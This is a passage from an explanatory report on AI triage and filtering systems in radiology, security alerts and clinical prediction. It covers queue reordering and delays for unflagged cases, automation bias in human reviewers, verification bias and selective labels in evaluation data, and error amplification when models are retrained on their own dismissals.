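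Adding an AI for subdural bleeding solved the problem for patients with that condition and barely affected those with blocked arteries. The third scenario added patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which neither AI was designed to detect, and these patients waited considerably longer. The table applies the formulas from the start of this section to that scenario, with the radiologist busy 80% of the time and all flagged scans in one group.

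| Condition | Does an AI look for it? | Wait in arrival order (min) | Wait with both AIs (min) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Large vessel occlusion | Yes | 120 | about 38 |
| Subdural haemorrhage | Yes | 120 | about 37 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | No | 120 | about 140 |

Patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait almost four times as long as those with subdural bleeding, although the researchers ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent. More accurate AIs would not fix this, because the only patients with subarachnoid bleeding who move up the queue are those the subdural AI flags by mistake, and an AI that made fewer mistakes would move up fewer of them. When the researchers made the subdural AI flag scans more freely, the delay for subarachnoid bleeding shrank until those patients waited less than they would have without the AI, while the time saved for patients with subdural bleeding also shrank.

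The researchers also tried ranking the flagged scans by urgency, with possible blocked arteries first. Patients with blocked arteries saved a little more time and those with subdural bleeding a little less, but the delay for subarachnoid bleeding was about the same. Nobody has yet checked these multi-AI results against a real department. Savings and delays are both largest with a single radiologist, so a hospital with several should expect smaller ones.

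A hospital that measures only the conditions its AIs look for will find that all of them are diagnosed faster, and it will miss the delay in diagnosing other conditions. To detect that delay, the hospital has to time every urgent diagnosis, including those of conditions that no AI looks for.

### A randomised trial of reordering

The largest real-world test of reordering is LungIMPACT, a trial in five hospital trusts of England's National Health Service (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners and other primary care staff had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. An AI called qXR analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could see its marks. The researchers randomly assigned days at each site to run with or without prioritization. On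 priority days, the software also alerted the reporting team to X-rays that looked abnormal, so that someone could read them at once. Because the AI was in use on both kinds of day, the trial tested reordering and cannot show whether having the AI is better than not having it.

| Median time from X-ray | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---:|---:|
| To the X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
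| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but when the researchers counted only those within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups. The cancers were also no less advanced at diagnosis.

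Woznitza, who led the trial, blames the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. "The bottleneck isn’t the reporting," he said in a statement from his hospital, UCLH (2026). Under national guidance, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 X-rays in the whole trial led to one that quickly. Moving an X-ray up the reporting queue helps little if a longer wait follows. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

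LungIMPACT provides much less evidence on whether reordering delayed the diagnosis of cancers that the AI failed to flag. Of 558 patients with lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the AI classed as normal. Radiologists or radiographers saw something abnormal on 22 of those X-rays, and these patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the human reader had found an abnormality. When neither had, the median was 177 days. But Woznitza and colleagues combined priority and ordinary days in this analysis, so it can't show whether reordering lengthened anyone's wait. Cancers that an AI misses are probably fainter, and would take longer to diagnose whatever order the X-rays were read in.

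The reporting times don't show whether unflagged X-rays waited longer either, because the published figures combine them with flagged ones. Reordering a fixed amount of work should leave the average wait about the same, but the median can fall while the slowest reports get slower. A quarter of reports took at least 93 hours on priority days, compared with 99 hours on other days, so any such slowdown must be within that slowest quarter.

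Moving flagged X-rays ahead may also have delayed some X-rays in the comparison group. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from an ordinary Monday would often still be waiting when Tuesday's flagged X-rays arrived and went ahead of them. If the hospitals kept all these X-rays in one queue, the trial would overstate how much time priority saved for flagged X-rays and understate how much it delayed the others.

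Any harm to patients with unflagged cancers was probably small in these hospitals. If reporting 13 hours sooner did not bring diagnoses forward, reporting a few hours later is unlikely to have delayed many diagnoses. That reasoning would not apply to a stroke, where treatment can begin within the hour.

The number of cancers left at the back of the queue depends on which findings move an X-ray up. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how hospitals in Greater Manchester chose these findings before letting an AI affect the queue. The best of three rules would have flagged 95.9% of 1,282 X-rays with visible lung cancer, leaving about 53 unflagged. It would also have flagged about 21% of X-rays without cancer, close to the share in the 10-minute example above.

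### Limits on how long a case can wait

One safeguard is a maximum wait, after which a case moves to the front however the AI ranked it. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested this in a simulation of the university hospital in Hamburg. They recorded how quickly X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists reported them, then simulated about a million X-rays. An AI ranked the X-rays by eight findings, the most urgent being pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, which can make it collapse).

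| Order of reading | Pneumothorax: average / longest (min) | Normal X-rays: average / longest (min) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrival order | 80 / 890 | 80 / 940 |
| AI set for few false alarms | 36 / 1,178 | 114 / 2,093 |
| AI set for few misses | 37 / 1,293 | 102 / 2,094 |
| AI set for few false alarms, with a maximum wait | 39 / 979 | 114 / 1,412 |
| Perfect AI | 30 / 320 | 132 / 2,087 |

Reordering the queue more than halved the average time to a pneumothorax report, but the longest time rose by almost five hours because the AI missed 18% of these cases and sent them to the back of the queue. Reducing the misses to 5% sent fewer pneumothorax cases to the back but did not shorten the longest time. The false-alarm rate for pneumothorax rose from 5% to 20%, so the cases the AI still missed had more X-rays ahead of them.

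The maximum wait worked better, taking more than three hours off the longest time for a pneumothorax and adding only 3 minutes to the average. The longest time was still an hour and a half more than in arrival order, so some risk remained. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the longest time was 932 minutes in arrival order, 2,144 with the AI alone and 1,357 with the AI and a maximum wait.

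A hospital can't eliminate the remaining delay just by lowering the limit. Baltruschat and colleagues point out that if the limit is too low, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority and the AI's ranking no longer matters. In the 10-minute example, about half of all cases would wait over an hour even if they were read in arrival order, so a one-hour limit would constantly push unflagged cases ahead of flagged ones. Fewer than 1% would wait over eight hours, so an eight-hour limit would rarely interfere with the AI's ranking, but it wouldn't help a missed emergency for the first eight hours.

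A limit on how long unflagged cases can wait doesn't give the readers more time. If cases keep arriving faster than people can read them, every unflagged case eventually reaches the limit, and flagged cases start to wait behind them. A manager can detect this shortage early by counting how many cases reach the limit each week. That number will rise long before flagged cases slow down, so the manager can add readers or decide openly which cases to leave unread.

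## How people act when the AI reports nothing

Some organisations have a person look at every case, including those the AI labels harmless. In PRAIM, a large German study of breast screening, radiologists still read the mammograms that software had tagged "normal". Such a system formally dismisses nothing, but the AI's label may affect how carefully the person looks. Experiments suggest that reviewers catch fewer of the AI's misses when they can see that it flagged nothing.

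### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is failing to act because an automated aid gave no prompt. A commission error is following a wrong prompt when better evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

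*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false prompts. Yet they scored higher overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid, according to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*. Someone who judged the aid only by that total would have approved of it and overlooked the omission errors.

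On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's team tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were taught beforehand about omission and commission errors, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. None of these remedies significantly affected omission errors, though the training did affect commission errors. It isn't surprising that "Verify" failed, because it could appear only when the aid gave an instruction, and an omission error begins when the aid gives none.

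Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent such errors either. In simulator trials that Aviation Today also describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

### Trust in alarms and trust in silence

A person can trust an aid's alarms without trusting its silence, or the reverse. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is quiet. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors.

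In principle, compliance should depend on the aid's precision, and reliance should depend on its negative predictive value. In the worked example these are 16% and 99.79%, so a reviewer has good reason to doubt each flag and to trust the aid when it doesn't flag a case. A reviewer who only glances at the unflagged cases is acting sensibly, but will still miss some of the 20 that the aid should have flagged.

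In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested how each kind of trust changes when an aid makes mostly one kind of error. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The aids in the other two groups each made 32 errors, which were all false alarms in one group and all missed failures in the other.

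The false alarms hurt performance more than the misses did. Students whose aid gave false alarms took an average of 1.9 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for those whose aid missed failures and 0.8 seconds for those with no aid. The false-alarm group also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, even while their own aid was silent and they had no need to check the gauge. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Earlier experiments by Dixon and Wickens with simulated drones had suggested the same, but they included only two or three errors of each kind. In one of them, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

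When the miss-prone aid failed to report a failure, students missed it too only 5% of the time, compared with 41% in Skitka's experiment. But Dixon and colleagues had told them to expect misses, the aid missed four failures in five, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. A reviewer who wrongly agrees with an AI's "normal" usually gets no such feedback. In the worked example, the AI is also wrong in only 20 of the 9,500 cases it calls normal, so reviewers have little experience that would teach them to rely on it less.

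Frequent false alarms may make people check more carefully when an AI reports nothing. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had students search blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were 95% accurate relied on the green ones, but the group whose red cues were only 75% accurate showed no sign of doing so. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red. As a safeguard, though, false alarms have a serious drawback, since they also cause alert fatigue.

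### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. One explanation, in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and never look at the right spot. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target.

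Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of cases involved cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in ordinary work. The radiologists could tell that the second reading was an experiment, so something other than prevalence may explain part of the difference.

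The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes Wolfe and colleagues' attempts, which included having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

If rarity makes people miss targets, an AI that removes easy normal cases could help them find more of the real cases that remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of real cases in the full queue and 88% in the pile that the AI flags, the two rates that Evans and colleagues found. The reviewer would find 70 of the 100 real cases in the worked example by reading the full queue, and about as many by reading only the flagged pile, which holds 80. The higher catch rate would make up for the 20 real cases that the AI wrongly dismissed. This estimate is probably too optimistic,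 because only 16% of the flagged cases are real, while the 88% rate comes from a set in which half were.

Some of the improvement may also come from readers being more suspicious. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had new readers examine 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of which involved cancer. In ordinary screening, the original readers had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. The new readers, working without AI, recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women.

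The effect hinders a reviewer who still reads the cases that the AI calls normal. In the worked example, only one unflagged case in 475 is real, compared with one in 100 in the original queue. If reviewers can see which cases the AI has flagged, they are searching the rest for even rarer targets.

### Radiologists who see wrong AI results

Researchers can measure the effect of a wrong verdict directly by planting errors in the AI's output. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did this with 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer. Radiologists read the whole set four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that a researcher had written but that were presented as an AI's. These results labelled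 four patients with cancer normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth had doubted the cover story. The table gives their error rates on those 12 X-rays.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI result shown | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
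| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong "abnormal" results reversed 60% to 70% of the correct decisions that the radiologists had made without AI, while wrong "normal" results reversed about 20% to 30%. The students in Skitka's study had likewise followed false prompts more often than they missed unannounced events. But a missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless CT scan. Because the radiologists missed very few of these cancers without AI, the wrong "normal" results raised their miss rate at least sevenfold.

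The exact figures are uncertain because four cancers and five radiologists give only 20 readings per session. Adding the box lowered the miss rate from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though no box appeared on X-rays labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the flagged X-rays and left them more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

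In a study of mammography software by Alberdi and colleagues, readers examined cancers that the software had failed to mark. Of the readers working without the software, 46% recognised the cancer, compared with 21% of those using it. The two groups were made up of different readers, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill.

Alberdi and colleagues think complacency is too simple an explanation for why readers miss disease that the software didn't mark, because even readers who distrust the software can make this error. A reader may run short of time after checking many false marks, or may treat the absence of a mark as evidence of health, which the designers never intended. Readers may also become less cautious about borderline cases because they expect the software to mark any that matter.

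An AI's genuine errors can have the same effect. Six weeks after their first reading, Al-Bazzaz's radiologists read the 758 mammograms again with a commercial AI's scores and marks. They changed their assessment from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious six times. After discussing the flagged cases, they missed 39 cancers they had found without the AI and found 16 they had missed before, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

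Most of the harm here came from the AI's "normal" results, because the radiologists were recalling far more women than the AI would have. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so most disagreements were over cases that only the radiologists found suspicious. They were most likely to defer to the AI when the signs were faint. The number of small invasive cancers they found fell from 134 to 119, and the number of larger ones fell from 134 to 128.

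AI still improves readers' average performance in many studies. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of cancer imaging in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 67% to 79%, though half of the studies raised concerns about bias. Average sensitivity can rise even while readers get worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses.

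### What a second look is worth

Radiologists may spend less time on an image once an AI has found nothing in it. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 chest X-rays. The radiologists could see the AI's results during two of the four months. When the AI found nothing, the average reading took 10.8 seconds with its result visible and 13.1 seconds without. When it found an abnormality, the times were almost the same, at 18.6 and 18.4 seconds.

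The study didn't measure accuracy, so the two seconds saved may previously have gone to wasted effort or to useful searching. The radiologists also read fewer abnormal X-rays in the months with AI, possibly because they could see the scores on the worklist and pick easier ones. An earlier study at health-screening centres, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, found instead that the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after the AI arrived, with a slight increase even for normal X-rays.

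The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, based on each experiment, of how many of the AI's 20 misses in the worked example a reviewer would still find after seeing the AI's verdict. Without seeing it, the reviewer would find 18, assuming the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. Each estimate reduces that 18 by the same proportion as detection fell in the experiment.

| Experiment | Found without the aid | Found when the aid wrongly reported nothing | Reviewer would find, of 20 |
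|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flight simulator | 97% | 59% | about 11 |
| Mammograms | 46% | 21% | about 8 |
| Chest X-rays | 97% | 67–79% | 12 to 15 |

A human check after the AI has called a case normal therefore catches some of the real cases the AI missed, but fewer than an independent reading would. The real number may be lower than these figures, because real cases were far more common in the experiments with X-rays and mammograms than they would be among the AI's 9,500 unflagged cases. At the speeds that Shin and colleagues measured, reading all 9,500 would take about 28 hours with the AI's verdict visible and 35 without it. Showing the verdict would save less than a fifth of the reading time and could lose between a sixth and more than half of the real cases that an independent reading would have caught.

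Hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision could avoid much of that loss. This may not be enough if reviewers let borderline cases go because they expect the AI to catch them. A stricter arrangement never shows reviewers the verdict and uses the AI only as a second detector, but this saves no reading time.

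## Why wrongly dismissed cases are missing from evaluation data

An organisation usually judges an AI system by comparing its verdicts with the outcomes of past cases. For a flagged case, the outcome is whatever the reviewer found. Nobody reviews a dismissed case, so its outcome stays blank or the software records it as "benign" when closing the case. When the organisation later uses these records to measure the AI's accuracy or train its replacement, the wrongly dismissed cases are either missing or labelled benign.

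### Blank labels and false "benign" labels

In the worked example, an evaluation that leaves out cases with blank labels covers only the 500 flagged cases, 80 of them real. The AI flagged all 80, so its measured recall is 100%, although its true recall is 80%. Its measured precision, 16%, is correct.

Recording the dismissed cases as benign gives the same false recall and also makes a better AI look worse. Suppose a replacement flags the same 500 cases plus the 20 real ones that the old AI missed. Its true precision is 19.2%, but its measured precision is 15.4% because the 20 new finds are labeled benign and count as false alarms. Measured recall is 100% for both AIs, so the old one would look better on these records because its measured precision is higher.

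Medical records often contain such labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Several definitions of sepsis depend on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as not having sepsis. If doctors test one group less often than another, a model trained on the records will underestimate that group's risk. Doctors have tended to undertest women for heart disease, for example, and a model that learned from their decisions might recommend tests for women less often.

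Security data has similar defaults. Tsegai and colleagues labelled an alert benign if it matched no recorded attack. That was fairly safe because the attacks were staged and the people who staged them had listed the steps. A live network has no such list. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Microsoft's GUIDE, the largest public collection of alerts, includes analysts' verdicts but lacks details of the investigations. A researcher therefore can't tell whether an analyst spent an hour on a "benign" alert or closed it in seconds. The survey also warns that tired analysts' labels may contain the biases that an AI is supposed to correct.

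Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, trained a system on analysts' triage decisions. Over six months it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. If analysts' decisions are also used as the correct answers when measuring this rate, an attack that both the analysts and the system dismiss counts as a correct dismissal.

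### Correcting for unchecked cases

Now suppose the organisation checks all 500 flagged cases and a random 95 of the 9,500 dismissed ones, and that every check is correct. Each of the 20 misses has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the audit has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of finding none of them, in which case measured recall is 100%. If the audit finds one miss, the AI flagged 80 of the 81 known real cases, and measured recall is still 98.8%.

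This calculation gives every checked case the same weight, although each checked dismissal represents 100 dismissed cases and each checked flag represents only itself. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It weights each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If people check a share *f* of the flagged cases and find *F* real ones, and check a share *d* of the dismissed cases and find *D* real ones, then:

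**corrected recall = (F / f) / (F / f + D / d)**

Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have the disease. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 50/55, or 91%. The correction divides each count by the share of that group who had a biopsy, so the 50 becomes about 67 (50 / 0.75) and the 5 becomes 50 (5 / 0.1). Sensitivity then falls to 67/117, or 57%, while specificity, the share of healthy patients the scan clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

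The correction becomes unreliable when the checks find very few misses. The table applies it to the audit of 95 dismissed cases.

| Misses found | Chance of this result | Recall without correction | Corrected recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 98.8% | 44% |
| 2 or more | under 2% | 97.6% or less | 29% or less |

Over many audits, the estimated number of misses would average the true 20. But a single audit can only give an estimate of 0, 100, 200 and so on, so the corrected recall is never close to 80%.

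Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published studies. In a 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the full examination, which found no disease in any woman whose test was negative. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single miss would have lowered it to 70%. The corrected figures in a 2003 study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer implied no missed cancers among roughly 2,300 men under 60 with the lowest PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers estimated that such a group would contain well over 100 cancers, based on another trial that had biopsied men whatever their PSA level. Resampling the data to get a margin of error doesn't solve this, because a resample can't contain misses if the original data have none.

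### When the checked cases are not typical

The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that, among cases with the same AI verdict, real cases are as likely to be checked as harmless ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". This holds when the dismissed cases to check are chosen at random, but people usually reopen a dismissed case for a reason, such as a complaint or a hunch. Suppose analysts reopened 95 dismissed cases that looked odd, and 5 of them were real. The correction would treat the 95 as typical of all dismissed cases, estimate 500 misses, and put recall at 14%.

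Medical researchers call this problem verification bias and have written about it since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers call it selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases them. In both fields, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for evaluating a new system therefore come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

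Researchers in the two fields have studied different versions of the problem. The Begg-Greenes correction suits a test whose recorded result decides who gets checked. Lakkaraju and colleagues were concerned with judges, who may act on things that never enter the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge and removes those the model ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with how many of the stricter judge's do. An AI with one fixed threshold does not allow this comparison, because it never treats the same kind of case more leniently.

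Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for cases that tested negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for pulmonary embolism in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had angiography, the definitive test. The researchers assumed that the other 74 had not had a clot because no evidence of one appeared later. Using a better check for positive results than for negative ones tends to make both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

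### Heart models that ranked untested patients backwards

A model can do worse than chance on the cases that nobody tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a hospital emergency department. Clinicians, not an AI, had decided whom to test. Within ten days of 2,437 visits, patients had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure that can show whether the heart's arteries are blocked. In another 65,854 visits, patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

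The researchers trained three models on ECGs from the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They used either treatment as a sign of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. They measured each model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients without the outcome above those with it.

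Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478 when measured against major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, so patients whom the models scored as safer were more likely to have such an event.

Schubert and colleagues think the reversal came from how doctors choose whom to test. Some forms of the disease often don't show on an ECG. Doctors test many patients with abnormal ECGs, but they test a patient with a normal one mainly when something else alarms them, such as chest pain or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore often goes with hidden disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat normal ones as dangerous. The untested patients with normal ECGs mostly had no alarming signs.

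The researchers' simulation makes the effect easier to follow. Hidden disease accounts for 70% of all disease in it. An alarming sign appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others, and doctors test 90% of patients who have the sign. Without the sign, they test 5% of patients with the most normal ECGs and 90% of those with the most abnormal. Those probabilities give the following rates of disease:

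| ECG | All patients | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most normal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Among patients with the most normal ECG, doctors test 81.5% of those who have hidden disease and 13.5% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease are therefore about six times (81.5/13.5) as high among the tested patients as among all patients with that ECG. A model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients would thus rank the most normal ECG as riskier than the most abnormal one, which is the wrong order for untested patients.

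In this simulation, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.38. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested, as estimated from the ECG, made no difference, because the ECG didn't contain the sign that had prompted the tests. Weighting by the true chance, which took the sign into account, raised the AUROC to 0.64. Real hospitals know the true chance only if they choose some patients for testing at random. Training only on the visible disease also gave 0.64, but requires records that distinguish the two kinds of disease.

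A second experiment fits this explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on ECGs from a Chinese hospital for different forms of the disease, then applied them to the same untested patients. The AUROC was 0.709 for the model of heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which usually show on an ECG, and 0.310 for the model of unstable angina, which often doesn't. A model for all forms together reached only 0.517, and unstable angina made up 70% of its positive training examples.

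The 30-day events are an imperfect proxy because a patient with a missed blockage may have no event within 30 days, and events also have other causes. Counting only deaths, or only events with a blood marker of heart damage, gave broadly similar results. But the main models learned to predict one outcome and were tested on another, which could explain part of the reversal. Even among catheterised patients, the unstable-angina model tended to rank those who had 30-day events below those who did not (AUROC 0.402). Doctors may also be less willing to operate on frail patients, who are more likely to die, and this would contribute to the reversal too. The study is therefore stronger evidence that good results among tested patients may not carry over to untested ones than it is evidence of why.

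### What can be known if nobody checked a dismissed case

If nobody has checked any of the 9,500 dismissed cases, anywhere from none to all of them could be real, so recall could be anywhere from under 1% (80/9,580) to 100%. Weighting can't help, because it would require dividing by the chance that a case was checked, which is zero. Chang and Wiens developed a method that replaces assumed negatives with estimated probabilities, but it also provides no information about patients who had no chance of a test.

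Outside information can narrow the range. An organisation that once had people read every case might know that at most 2% of cases are real. Or it might later hear from victims that the AI dismissed some real cases.

| What the organisation knows | Possible misses | Possible recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the results for flagged cases | 0 to 9,500 | 0.8% to 100% |
| At most 2% of all cases are real | 0 to 120 | 40% to 100% |
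| Eight dismissed cases proved to be real | 8 to 9,500 | 0.8% to 91% |
| Both of these | 8 to 120 | 40% to 91% |

The upper limit on the base rate depends on the assumption that the mix of cases hasn't changed, but a random audit does not. Even an audit of 95 dismissed cases that found no misses would suggest, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 300 of all the dismissed cases were misses, which puts recall at 21% or higher.

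Comparing two AIs' recall is easier than measuring either one's. If reviewers check every case that either AI flags, and one AI finds 80 real cases and the other 90, the second has 12.5% higher recall however many cases both missed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the observed data can sometimes rule out the current algorithm as one of the best available, even when the missing outcomes could be anything. Researchers can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

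### Retraining on the AI's own dismissals

When an organisation retrains its AI on stored verdicts, it trains the new AI to repeat the old one's misses. In the worked example, the 20 wrong labels cover a fifth of all the real cases, but an engineer might dismiss them as noise because they are only 0.2% of the 10,000 labels.

Suppose each new model finds 80% of the kinds of cases labeled real in its training data and none of the kinds labeled benign. Its test data come from the same records as its training data.

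| Model | Real cases found, of 100 | Recall measured on stored labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| First, trained on correct labels | 80 | 80% |
| Second | 64 | 80% |
| Third | 51 | 80% |
| Fourth | 41 | 80% |

This illustration is pessimistic because a real model may recognise a case its predecessor missed if that case resembles one the predecessor caught. Still, by the fourth model in the illustration, recall has halved and the measurement hasn't changed.

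Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this kind of decline with intensive-care records. Their model predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours, and they updated it every year. They assumed that a false prediction of death could lead doctors to stop trying to cure the patient, who might then die, and that this death would become a label for the next update. Over time, such a model can come to predict its own earlier outputs while its measured performance looks stable or even improves. They simulated false alarms, but note that the same results hold if false negatives change the labels instead.

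Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where doctors don't see its predictions. Such a trial can't detect this problem, since hidden predictions don't change any labels. Adam and colleagues also found that correcting a random half of the model's errors could limit the damage more than moving the threshold to halve the error rate. Moving the threshold removes only the errors closest to it, whereas random correction also fixes some that the model was confident about.

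*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a general description of retraining in which each round adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the model. In that description people label a random selection, but when an AI filters alerts, they label only what it flags, so new human labels never correct its errors on the cases it dismisses.

Discarding the dismissed cases instead of labeling them benign doesn't make retraining safe either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple counterexample about a lender. Every applicant would repay, but the model is so simple that raising its score for one group lowers it for the other. It starts by accepting only the smaller group, a tenth of applicants. They all repay, so each retraining raises their score and lowers the score of the other 90%, whose outcomes the lender never observes.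 Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have removed the difference between the groups.

### Why a learner must sometimes flag cases that look harmless

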